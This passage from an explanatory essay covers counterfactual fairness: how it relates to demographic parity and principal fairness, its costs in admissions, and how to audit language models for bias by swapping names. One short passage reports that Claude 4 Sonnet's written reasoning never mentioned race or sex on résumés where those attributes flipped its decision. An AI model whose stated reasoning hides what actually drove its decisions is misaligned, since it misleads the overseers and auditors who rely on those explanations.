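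Even when a path is acceptable, someone must decide how large the effect along it may be. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company starts using an AI system to set salaries, and men's pay falls. A court forbids any direct effect of sex and permits an indirect effect through job-related qualifications, but requires that indirect effect to be as large in the new salaries as in the old ones. Plečko and Bareinboim call the general principle causal predictive parity.

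It prevents a company from obtaining permission for a path and then exaggerating that path's effect. Its weakness is that it treats the old salaries as the correct standard. If the company had previously overpaid for a qualification that mostly men had, the new system would have to keep overpaying for it. Beigang's causal relevance condition has the same weakness.

### Which quantity to report

The choice depends on the question, which is best settled before computing anything. Anyone who reports an average effect as evidence of fairness should also report the range for the flip share. The last column lists the answers for the single-cutoff rule.

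| Question | Quantity to report | What it depends on | Single-cutoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would this applicant's decision have changed? | Her individual-level effect, or its range | A full causal model, including ρ | With a score of 65: yes, if ρ = 1 |
| How many people's decisions depend on A? | Flip share | Monotonicity, or else only a range | 34.1%, or 34.1% to 65.9% |
| How much does A change the admission rate? | Average effect over everyone, or over one group | The standard fairness model | 34.1 points |
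| Does A matter more for some kinds of people? | Average effect at each value of the pre-existing traits | The same model, and enough people at each value | No such traits on record |
| Does the decision-maker respond to A itself? | Direct effect among people with the same traits and mediators | No unrecorded causes that distort the comparison | 0 points |
| Why do the groups' admission rates differ? | Observed gap, split into direct, indirect and spurious parts | The standard fairness model | Entirely indirect, through the score |

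## Comparing the criterion with demographic parity and counting its costs

Demographic parity is much easier to check than counterfactual fairness because an auditor needs only each group's admission rate, not a causal model. If the two criteria were equivalent, she could ignore the questions about an individual that the data can't settle. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the criteria are nearly equivalent and prove a theorem in each direction. In a reply, Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in simple cases but rejects the converse.

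### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Suppose U has the same distribution in every group, as it does in the admissions example. Then every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. To prove this, take Definition 5 for people in group a with features x, and average both sides over everyone in group a. This leaves

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | A = a)

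The left side is the share of group a that actually receives decision y. The right side is the share that would receive it with attribute a′. Because U is distributed alike in both groups, this is also the share of group a′ that actually receives decision y. Therefore

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

which is demographic parity. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic had independently shown the same thing a few months earlier.

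Rosenblatt and Witter treat the independence of U and A as part of the criterion. In their view, U represents what people can control, and it would be wrong for a person's merit to depend on race. But Kusner and colleagues require only that no observed variable causes U. U can also include things nobody controls, such as luck on the day. Independence is a further assumption about the population, and it fails if something influences both A and U.

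Imai and Jiang give an example where a counterfactually fair rule violates demographic parity. Each person has a feature X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and belongs to group 1 with probability X. A rule that selects everyone whose X is at least 0.4 is counterfactually fair, because group membership doesn't affect X. But it selects 84% of group 1 and only 36% of group 0.

### From parity to counterfactual fairness

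The converse theorem states that a trivial modification can make any predictor with parity counterfactually fair. The proof has three steps:

1. Start with a predictor h(X, A) that satisfies parity.
2. Define the latent variable as that predictor's output, U = h(X, A). Parity guarantees that this U is independent of A.
3. Define a new predictor that simply returns U. Changing A while holding U fixed changes nothing, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

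The new predictor gives everybody the same result as the old one. Only the causal model has changed, and it was chosen in the proof to suit the predictor.

The perverse admissions rule admits applicants from group 0 who score at least 70 and applicants from group 1 who score below 60. It satisfies demographic parity, but under the original model it treats every applicant unfairly. The theorem still covers this rule, because we can define U as "admitted" or "rejected" and declare that U doesn't change with group.

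The perverse rule is fair under the rival causal model from earlier, where group-1 scores are 60 − U. In that model, nearly everyone who scores above 70 in group 0 would score below 60 in group 1, and the rule would admit them either way. The corrected rule is unfair under the same model. Both rules satisfy parity and both models fit the data, so we can't use parity to determine which rule is fair.

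Silva calls the mistake reification, which here means treating a number computed from someone's record as if it had helped cause that record. Rosenblatt and Witter do acknowledge that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once somebody has specified a causal model. They consider a designer who is free to choose the model. The theorem is correct in that case, but it is little use to an applicant, who wants to know what would have happened to her in the real world.

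Silva's own counterexample is a predictor that measures how far each person is from their group's average:

Ŷ = (X − μ<sub>A</sub>) / σ<sub>A</sub>

where μ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>A</sub> are the mean and standard deviation in the person's group. In the admissions example, this is the corrected score on a different scale. It satisfies parity whatever ρ is, but as the earlier calculation showed, it is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1.

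Parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong enough assumptions. Suppose group membership lowers everyone's score by exactly ten points, and the university uses a weighted sum of the score and the group, cX + dA. Parity then requires d = 10c, so the prediction must be a multiple of the corrected score, possibly plus a constant. Both assumptions are necessary. The perverse rule isn't a weighted sum, and it satisfies parity but treats everyone unfairly even when the ten-point effect is exact.

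| Situation | Does counterfactual fairness imply parity? | Does parity imply counterfactual fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| U is independent of A, and every path from A counts as unfair | Yes | Not in general |
| The same, but A shifts everyone's score equally and the predictor is a weighted sum of A and X | Yes | Yes |
| Something influences both A and the predictor's inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
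| Some paths from A count as fair | Not in general | Not in general |
| Entry into the data depends on A | Not in general | Not in general |

A rule can satisfy path-specific fairness but violate demographic parity, or the reverse. If choice of department is a fair path, an impartial university may admit men and women at different rates. The corrected rule satisfies parity, but its decision about an applicant can depend on the group recorded on her form, which violates a version of path-specific fairness that forbids only the direct path.

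### The law-school data again

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors of first-year grades on the law-school data. They divided students into four groups by race and sex and checked for parity with the Kruskal-Wallis test. It ranks all the students together and tests whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. A small p-value is evidence against parity.

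| Predictor | p-value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All features, race and sex | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |
| Race and sex left out | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.933 |
| Latent variable (level 2) | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Residuals (level 3) | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Predictions standardised within each group | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Predictions matched by rank within each group | 0.998 | 0.921 |

The last two are simple methods that adjust the full model's predictions until the groups match. Both were more accurate than the latent-variable model and needed no causal model. The residual method was more accurate still, but it failed the parity test.

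The same test on the estimated background variables gave p-values of 0.951 for the latent variable, 0.013 for the residual of college grades and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the residual of LSAT scores. The LSAT residual therefore still depends on race or sex, contrary to the assumption behind level 3. Adding the effects of race and sex separately may be too simple, or the scores may be distributed differently within each group.

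Rosenblatt and Witter present level 3 as a method that is ostensibly counterfactually fair but lacks demographic parity. Silva correctly objects that an algorithm built on a wrong causal model is not evidence about the definition. The failed test is the warning sign, described earlier, that something in the model is false.

The result of 0.951 means only that the groups' average ranks differ no more than one would expect by chance, not that independence is 95% likely. The test can miss differences in spread.

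Silva also objects to how Rosenblatt and Witter label the predictor that leaves out race and sex. They call it level 1 of the original method, but it is fairness through unawareness, which counterfactual fairness was designed to replace.

### Who comes out ahead within a group

Rosenblatt and Witter took 40 Black men from the data and compared how each method ranked them. The two simple adjustments kept the full model's order by design. The other three methods produced orders that differed greatly from the full model's and from one another. Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair method should preserve the order within each group, so if one Black man does better than another under an unfair prediction, he should still do better under the fair one.

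Preserving the full model's order within each racial group has some appeal, since a rejected applicant might reasonably ask why a correction for race moved him below another Black applicant. But Silva points out that we should expect methods that use different information to rank people differently, especially when grades are hard to predict. To show this, Silva applied the rank-matching adjustment to the students' true first-year grades and, separately, to the full model's predictions. The two orders agreed poorly, even though neither involved a causal method. The full model's order is a poor guide to how the students actually did, so preserving it has little value in itself.

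The instability still matters to the students, because the latent-variable model and the simple adjustments all passed the parity test but would favour different people. A school could choose among them for reasons that would not show up in any group statistic.

### What a failed parity test can refute

If U is independent of A, counterfactual fairness implies parity, so a rule that clearly fails parity is not counterfactually fair. The single-cutoff rule fails parity badly, so under this assumption the auditor can conclude that it is not counterfactually fair without knowing ρ or anyone's counterfactual score. A rule that satisfies parity can still be counterfactually unfair, as the perverse rule showed.

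Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, apply this reasoning to the 1973 admissions, where the gap between men's and women's admission rates was more than ten times its standard error. They prove that counterfactual fairness would imply equal rates here, even if an unrecorded factor influences both the choice of department and the decision. The proof assumes that nothing influences both sex and the other variables, and that applying to Berkeley didn't select men and women differently.

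If those assumptions hold, the admissions violated the basic criterion. But the basic criterion also counts the effect of sex on applicants' choice of department, so the violation doesn't show the admissions committee did anything wrong. To judge the committee, an auditor has to test the version of the criterion that holds the department fixed.

If there are no unrecorded common causes, that version implies that each department admits men and women at the same rate, as Berkeley's departments roughly did. But the statistician William Kruskal objected that another factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the decision. A comparison within departments could then hide discrimination or create a false appearance of it.

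Bhadane and colleagues therefore use a test that allows for such a common cause. For each department x, fairness implies

max<sub>a</sub> P(X = x, Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + max<sub>a</sub> P(X = x, Ŷ = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

To see why, imagine sending every applicant to department x. If the department ignores sex, it would admit some share of them and reject the rest. The share of all men who apply there and get in can't exceed the share it would admit, and the share of all women who apply there and are turned away can't exceed the share it would reject, so the two can't add up to more than 100%. If 80% of all men applied to the department and got in, while 30% of all women applied and were turned away, the total would be 110%, and the department must have treated some people differently because of their sex.

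They tested this on the six largest departments by drawing a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the inequality. They still call the question of whether Berkeley was fair undecidable from these data, because a model in which the committee discriminated could have produced the same records.

The test was unlikely to find discrimination at Berkeley anyway. The total can exceed 100% only if the share of men applying to a department and the share of women applying to it add up to more than 100%. That is unlikely when applicants are spread over six departments, however unfairly a department treats them.

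### Other group criteria for other kinds of data

Parity isn't always the right group criterion to test. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the right criterion depends on how the data arose. They assume that nothing in the model causes A, and that A and the outcome don't affect each other but are associated only because of how the data were produced.

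| How A becomes associated with the recorded outcome | Example | Matching group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A affects how the outcome is recorded | Race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
| A and the outcome affect who enters the data | Illness and wealth both affect who has a laboratory test | Equalized odds |
| A and the features affect who enters the data | A bank has records only of people who chose to borrow from it | Calibration |

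Calibration means that people who receive the same prediction have equally good outcomes on average, whatever their group. For example, accepted borrowers repay at the same rate in every group.

A hypothetical example shows why the source of the data matters. Suppose 10% of rich people and 10% of poor people have a disease. All rich people and all ill poor people have a laboratory test, but only a third of healthy poor people do. Among those tested, 10% of the rich and 25% of the poor are ill. If a classifier flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, regardless of wealth, it will flag 18% of the rich people tested and 30% of the poor people tested.

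Demographic parity fails in these data even though wealth never affects the classifier's result. Equalized odds holds, because the classifier flags ill people at the same rate in both groups, and healthy people at the same rate in both groups. An auditor who tested for parity would wrongly conclude that the classifier was unfair.

Anthis and Veitch describe their matches as equivalences, and suggest that designers use existing tools for group fairness to achieve counterfactual fairness. This also requires faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't happen to cancel exactly. The corrected rule violates it, because the ten points it adds to group-1 scores exactly cancel the ten they lost, and the perverse rule violates it too. A tool that trains a predictor to satisfy parity searches for such cancellations, so faithfulness is least plausible when a designer uses such a tool. The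 matches therefore seem safer for detecting unfairness than for removing it.

The match with calibration also can't hold for every predictor. A bank that approves everyone is counterfactually fair, but its approvals are calibrated only if both groups repay at the same rate. The match seems to hold only for predictors that use all the relevant information in the features that A doesn't affect.

### Parity among people with the same ability

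*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, from May 2026, connects the two criteria more closely. As described earlier, it redraws a person's luck in the imagined world, which turns counterfactual fairness into parity among people with the same latent ability V. This is stricter than ordinary parity because the predictions must match at every level of ability, not just overall. The result requires V to be independent of A and recoverable from the recorded features, so a single exam score that mixed preparation with luck wouldn't be enough.

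The method adjusts the output of an existing predictor. It finds a person's rank r among members of their own group with the same V, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages them:

Ŷ = Σ<sub>a′</sub> w<sub>a′</sub> Q<sub>v,a′</sub>(r)

Here w<sub>a′</sub> is the share of the population in group a′, and Q<sub>v,a′</sub>(r) is the original prediction at rank r among members of that group with ability v.

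Suppose preparation and luck together make up U in the admissions example, and the university can tell them apart. An applicant in group 1 has 4 points of preparation and 1 of luck, so she scores 65. If the original prediction is the score, she is at the 57th percentile of equally prepared applicants in group 1. An equally prepared applicant at the same percentile in group 0 scores 75. If the groups are the same size, her fair prediction is the average of the two scores, 70. Someone with the same preparation but worse luck would get a lower prediction, whereas a level 2 predictor, which uses only preparation, would give both the same prediction.

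When ability, V, is continuous, few people have exactly the same value, so the method groups them into intervals. Narrower intervals group more similar people but contain fewer of them. With the best choice of width, the bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of people, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

A simulation in the same work shows how ordinary parity can match the wrong people. Higher ability raises the feature in one group and lowers it in the other, much as in the rival admissions model. Enforcing ordinary parity removed the gap between the groups but left a quarter of the counterfactual unfairness. The new method removed both, though its prediction error was 18% higher.

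The results on the law-school data depended heavily on how the researchers estimated V. All figures are relative to the original predictor, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Source of V | Method | Prediction error | Unfairness at the same V | Gap in overall parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Level 2 predictor | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal model | Ordinary parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
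| Causal model | Parity at the same V | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder | Level 2 predictor | 1.003 | 0.400 | 0.687 |
| Autoencoder | Ordinary parity | 1.024 | 16.600 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | Parity at the same V | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

With the causal model's estimate of V, the new method was almost as accurate as ordinary parity and much fairer. With the autoencoder's estimate, it removed most of the unfairness it measured but left 77% of the overall gap between races. The autoencoder's V probably still contained information about race, so people with "the same ability" were already divided by race. The low unfairness score would then be misleading, and the failure to achieve ordinary parity reveals the problem.

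A designer can also accept some unfairness in return for accuracy by mixing the original and the fair predictions. In theory, an equal mix leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter of the extra error that full fairness would cause.

### Policies that every stakeholder would trade for another

So far, the cost of fairness has been less accurate prediction. Nilforoshan and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, ask what happens when a university with limited places makes decisions under the criterion. They suppose that each stakeholder values an applicant according to

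u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | X = x) + λ · 1(belongs to the target group)

Here λ is zero or positive, and 1(…) equals 1 for members of a group the university wants to admit more of and 0 for everyone else. Stakeholders may disagree about λ. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy that uses no more places is better for every stakeholder.

They prove that policies satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every joint distribution of people's actual and counterfactual features. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

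- Stakeholders agree on whom it is worthwhile to admit at all, and on the order of applicants within each group.
- The value of applicants varies continuously, without large numbers of people tied at the same value.
- The fairness condition applies within a finite number of categories of applicants, at least two of which contain members of every group.

The simulation has 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and test scores. The university sees only race and the test score. With λ = 0.25, the best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission, whatever their score. Other policies with the same number of places produced more graduates and also admitted more people from the target group.

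A second theorem explains the lottery. It assumes that an applicant with any given score might have had any possible score if she had belonged to the other group. Under the criterion, the chance of admission for the applicant most likely to be admitted must equal the average chance over all the scores she might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same maximum chance. Applying the criterion to the people in that group then gives everyone in the first group the same chance too.

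If the university also recorded something that race doesn't affect, such as age in the paper's example, it could use that. It would then admit people by age alone and ignore their test scores.

The theorem has an exception that covers the admissions example. If group membership changes everyone's score by the same amount, each applicant has only one counterfactual score, and the argument fails. The university can then set cutoffs that differ by that amount, as the corrected rule does. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant effects are rare in practice.

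This exception makes the exact criterion very sensitive to ρ. The corrected rule is fair at ρ = 1. If ρ is 0.99 and the scores are jointly normal, any score in one group could be paired with any score in the other, so only a lottery is fair. Yet the corrected rule would change only 4.5% of decisions at that correlation.

Suppose 500 people apply from each group and the university has 500 places. A lottery would admit about 250 people from each group, and their average score would be about their group's mean. If the university instead set cutoffs of 71 for group 0 and 59 for group 1, it would admit about 230 and 270 people respectively, who would score on average 7.9 points above their group's mean. If applicants with higher scores are more likely to graduate, anyone who wants more graduates, more members of group 1, or both would prefer the cutoffs to the lottery.

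This is a good reason not to require exact counterfactual fairness when the counterfactuals are uncertain. It is a weaker objection to the approximate version, which allows a small chance of a different decision. "Every stakeholder" also includes only people whose preferences fit the formula. It leaves out a person who cares whether the decision about an applicant depended on her race, and who might accept having fewer graduates to prevent that.

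### What the prediction is for

Silva responds to worries about the criterion's drawbacks by separating predictions from decisions. The criterion limits the information a prediction may use, but a university can pursue other aims when it acts on the prediction, for example by admitting a minimum number of students from some background. Silva says that anyone who expects the criterion to settle every question about allocating places has misunderstood it. This is reasonable, but when the lottery theorem's conditions hold, a counterfactually fair prediction based on the same records would also have to ignore the score.

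Silva's stronger argument is that predicting graduation, and calling a policy better when it produces more graduates, is itself a choice. If students from one group graduate less often because of how society or the university treats them, an accurate predictor of graduation passes that disadvantage on to the next applicants. Silva writes that predicting such an outcome as it stands can be "a perversion of how machine learning algorithms are meant to serve the public".

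Silva also takes the opposing view seriously. An admissions officer who has seen students from a disadvantaged group struggle and drop out may think it kinder to admit only those who are exceptionally well prepared. That reasoning assumes that the student must bear all the consequences of failure. A university could instead make it easy for students to transfer to a programme that suits them better. It could also use the ordinary prediction to screen out only the highest-risk applicants and then rank the rest by the fair prediction.

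These proposals need money and cooperation that a designer may not have. If a university tries to be fair by admitting more students who are likely to struggle but provides no support, it harms those students. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather compare the expected results of different policies directly and include any preference for diversity in the formula. But someone must still decide which results count, so Silva's point about graduation still applies.

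Sometimes fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. Anthis and Veitch prove that the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on biased data can also be the most accurate of all predictors in an unbiased population. In the laboratory example, a classifier trained on the tested patients would learn to treat poverty as a sign of illness, because 25% of the tested poor are ill, compared with 10% of the tested rich. The rates are equal in the whole population, so treating poverty this way would make the classifier's predictions worse there.

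Their theorem covers bias that arises because either the features or the outcome affects who enters the data. If the outcome does, it must also be equally common in the data and in the population. The laboratory example doesn't quite meet that condition, since 14% of the tested patients are ill compared with 10% of the population, so the classifier would need an adjustment. The theorem doesn't cover errors in recording the outcome. It also doesn't apply when A really affects the outcome, as with a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. The conflict with accuracy is most serious in cases of this second kind.

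### Principal fairness and fair results

Imai and Jiang's criterion, principal fairness, considers how a decision would affect a person, so it does not require imagining that person as a different race. In their example, a judge decides whether to detain someone who has been arrested, and the outcome is whether that person commits a new crime. People fall into four categories: those who would commit a new crime whether detained or released, those who would not in either case, those who would only if released, and those who would only if detained. Within each category, principal fairness requires the judge to detain the same share of each racial group.

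In a numerical example, a judge detains 80% of the people who would commit a crime whether or not they were detained, and 20% of those who would not commit one in either case. These rates are the same in both groups, but the groups contain different proportions of each category, so the judge detains 50% of one group and 44% of the other. The decisions satisfy principal fairness but not demographic parity.

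Neither principal fairness nor counterfactual fairness implies the other. The rule that selected everyone with X of at least 0.4 was counterfactually fair, but it violated principal fairness because it selected 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0 within every category. Raising the cutoff for group 1 to 0.8 satisfies principal fairness, because the rule then selects 36% of both groups in every category. But the rule is no longer counterfactually fair, because a person with X = 0.6 would get a different decision in the other group.

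Principal fairness also depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe, namely what a detained person would have done if released. Imai and Jiang can estimate it if detention never makes anyone more likely to commit a crime and the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying principal fairness are also almost always strongly Pareto dominated.

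A fair decision can still have unequal results. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fairness in what a decision-maker does from fairness in what happens to people afterwards, and define a counterfactual version of each. A job-training programme might admit people without regard to group, but some may be unable to finish because they lack transport or have to care for relatives. In the job-training data they studied, one demographic group had a nearly 20% lower probability of getting an internship than another. Their method looks for policies that balance both kinds of fairness against the decision-maker's goal. On the job-training data and data from a motor insurer, it improved both kinds with what they describe as a modest loss of revenue.

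## Testing language models and other deployed systems by changing the attribute

Someone who can run a decision system can test it without a causal model. They run it twice on the same case, such as a résumé, changing only a name, a pronoun or a stated group. If the decisions differ, and the difference isn't due to random variation between runs, the system responded to the change.

Like the name swap at the invented university, the test measures only the direct effect of the perceived attribute. Any effects of the applicant's actual group on her schooling, work history or way of writing remain in the file. A language model would pass if it ignored names but rewarded unpaid internships, which applicants from poorer families can rarely afford. In *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests for language models that make decisions, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that swapping names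 isn't the counterfactual Kusner and colleagues defined, because it changes only "a surface proxy for perceived demographics".

A name swap can also miss a model's direct response to group when other details that reveal the group stay the same in both versions. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that résumés can reveal a person's background even without a name, but notes that this alone doesn't show an effect on hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did find such an effect. When they added a line to anonymous résumés about belonging to a college's alumni network, several models favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges over candidates from two mostly White ones.

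Some teaching material describes a different comparison under the same name. Google's *Fairness*, a lesson for practitioners, describes checking whether a model treats two candidates from different groups alike when their qualifications are identical. This is useful when few people have stated their group (6% of applicants in the lesson's example). But the candidates are two different people, who can have different values of U even when their qualifications are the same.

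### Counting flips in both directions

The great advantage of testing over ordinary records is that the tester sees both decisions for the same input and can count how often they differ. An analyst with only records has to work out the flip share from an average effect, which means either assuming monotonicity or settling for a range. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, call the counted share an "Unfairness Score".

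Suppose a tester runs 100 résumés through a system, each with two names.

| | Second name: yes | Second name: no |
|---|---|---|
| First name: yes | 40 | 10 |
| First name: no | 10 | 40 |

Three quantities describe the table:

- The positive switch rate is the share of the first name's rejections that become acceptances: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- The negative switch rate is the share of the first name's acceptances that become rejections: also 10 of 50, or 20%.
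- The average gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates: 50% − 50% = 0.

The flip share is 20%, although the average gap is zero. The switch rates also depend on how selective the system is. If it accepted only 20 résumés under each name and 10 decisions still flipped in each direction, the positive switch rate would be 12.5% and the negative switch rate would be 50%, meaning that half the accepted candidates would be rejected under the other name.

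Something similar happens with real models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked fourteen language models whether to call candidates for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. The table shows five of the models. A positive gap favours White-sounding names. The flip shares are calculated from the published counts.

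| Model | Gap (percentage points) | Yes only with White-sounding name | Yes only with Black-sounding name | Flip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

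Gemma's gap is about four times as large as GPT-oss's but changed only a fifth as many decisions. GPT-oss accepted only about 13% of candidates, and more than two-fifths of the White-named candidates it accepted would have lost their callback under a Black-sounding name.

The 11.7% figure for GPT-oss may include answers that changed for reasons other than race. Gao and colleagues ran each profile once at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. They assumed this made the answers repeatable, but it doesn't always. A model might also change its answer when one White-sounding name replaces another. To separate these explanations, a tester needs to run the same profile again unchanged, and also run it with a different name from the same group.

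### Telling a flip from noise

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the first control for medical decisions. They gave models sixteen invented patients, asked for a series of decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid, and repeated the identical request, ten times for most models. A model's instability floor is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. For their main model, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the floor was 8.7%, ranging from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The request didn't define that last category, so some of the disagreement may reflect an unclear question. Across six models the floor ran from 2.5% to 23.7%, with the two smallest models of known size at opposite ends, so an auditor can't use one model's floor to judge another.

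The formula for the expected flip rate shows what to do with the floor. Let p₀ be the chance that the model says yes to a case with the first name, and p₁ the chance with the second. If the tester runs each version once, the decisions differ with probability

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

Two runs with the first name differ with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀), and two runs with the second with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁). Expanding the products gives

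expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose the chance of a yes is 50% with one name and 60% with the other. Two runs with the same name would disagree 50% of the time for the first name and 48% for the second, so the average floor is 49%. Two runs with different names would be expected to disagree 50% of the time. Swapping the name therefore changes the candidate's chances by ten percentage points but raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor, so a flip rate close to the floor is poor evidence of fairness.

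The direction of the flips is more informative. If the name makes no difference, a flip is equally likely to go either way, and McNemar's test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If 20 of 100 résumés flip, that figure is about 4% for a 15-to-5 split and 12% for a 14-to-6 split. The test needs only one run of each version, but it can't detect real effects that cancel out, as may happen when 10 résumés flip each way.

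To find those, the tester has to repeat each case. With three runs of each version, even a complete reversal (three acceptances under one name and three rejections under the other) has a p-value of 10%. With four runs of each, the p-value is 3%. A model that is equally likely to accept or reject will still produce a complete four-run reversal about once in 128 attempts, so a tester with hundreds of such cases should expect a few by chance and run those cases again. Smaller effects need far more runs. The tester needs nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in the acceptance rate from 50% to 60% on one résumé.

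For estimating only the average gap, testing more cases is better than repeating the same ones. If changing the attribute flips the decision on 20 of 100 résumés, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about nine percentage points either way. If 10% of decisions flip, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 7,800 pairs.

Most of the noise comes from a minority of cases. In the main model's results, 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision came out the same all ten times. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried to remove the noise:

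- **Majority vote:** taking the commonest answer of five runs reduced the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%.
- **Temperature 0:** this removed all disagreement in three of four models running on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. A model on an outside company's servers still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons.

Either method changes the system under test. If an employer uses single runs at the ordinary temperature, the tester should test that.

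A third way is to reuse the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* with Ministral-3, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. When they repeated an unchanged request with a new seed, the model's decision on strong opioids changed 17% of the time. When they changed the patient's stated race or sex, the decision changed 19% of the time with a new seed and 8% with the same seed. A tester can't compare the 8% with the 17%, because only the 17% includes changes caused by a new seed.

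Like the admissions lottery, a model that samples a new answer on each run would fail the stricter version of the criterion but could satisfy Definition 5. A tester can estimate the probabilities that Definition 5 compares by running the model repeatedly.

When a test covers more than two groups, the range of their scores should be compared with the range across the same number of repeated runs. The range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times as large as the difference between two, even when no group differs from any other. Morla and colleagues at first compared the range across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity.

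### Hiring audits

The method is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back fictitious applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. Garg and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers that flag toxic comments by swapping identity words, and found that a classifier could rate "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight".

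The first audits of chat models differed on which groups the models favoured. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) wrote short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and found that models favoured women and minorities. Telling the model not to discriminate removed most of the effect. Other early audits found penalties for minority applicants. Gao and colleagues tested one model from 2023 and thirteen later ones. The 2023 model favoured White-sounding names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment had found among US employers. None of the later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

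Karvonen and Marks tested whether the reassuring results would hold with more realistic prompts. They used real résumés from information technology and told the models in every test not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open models had racial gaps below about two percentage points. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the racial gaps favoured Black candidates, and the gaps by sex favoured women.

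Details of the prompt changed the results in ways that would be hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but asking them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity was causing the gap, but they found similar gaps after deleting it. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so someone who read only the explanations would have missed every flip.

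In a more recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) fixed their main analysis in advance and sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. For Black applicants, the difference in shortlisting was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Before accepting a null result, they tested whether their method could detect disparities by planting artificial ones in the triage rankings. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

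This doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, because the models are newer and the prompts were minimal. Large penalties against Black-sounding names now seem uncommon in simple screening tests, but an employer can't infer much from this about its own system, which has its own instructions and job descriptions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Indian names. It tested 80 named versions of each résumé and found no overall difference in scores, but possible differences for particular combinations of model and job.

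The test should also cover every step that receives the name. Some employers use one model to summarise résumés and another step to choose among the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studies how names change the evaluative wording of such summaries, and warns that small studies may miss rare but serious effects. A tester who swaps the name only after the first model has written the summary can't detect any effect of the name on that wording.

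### Medicine and chat

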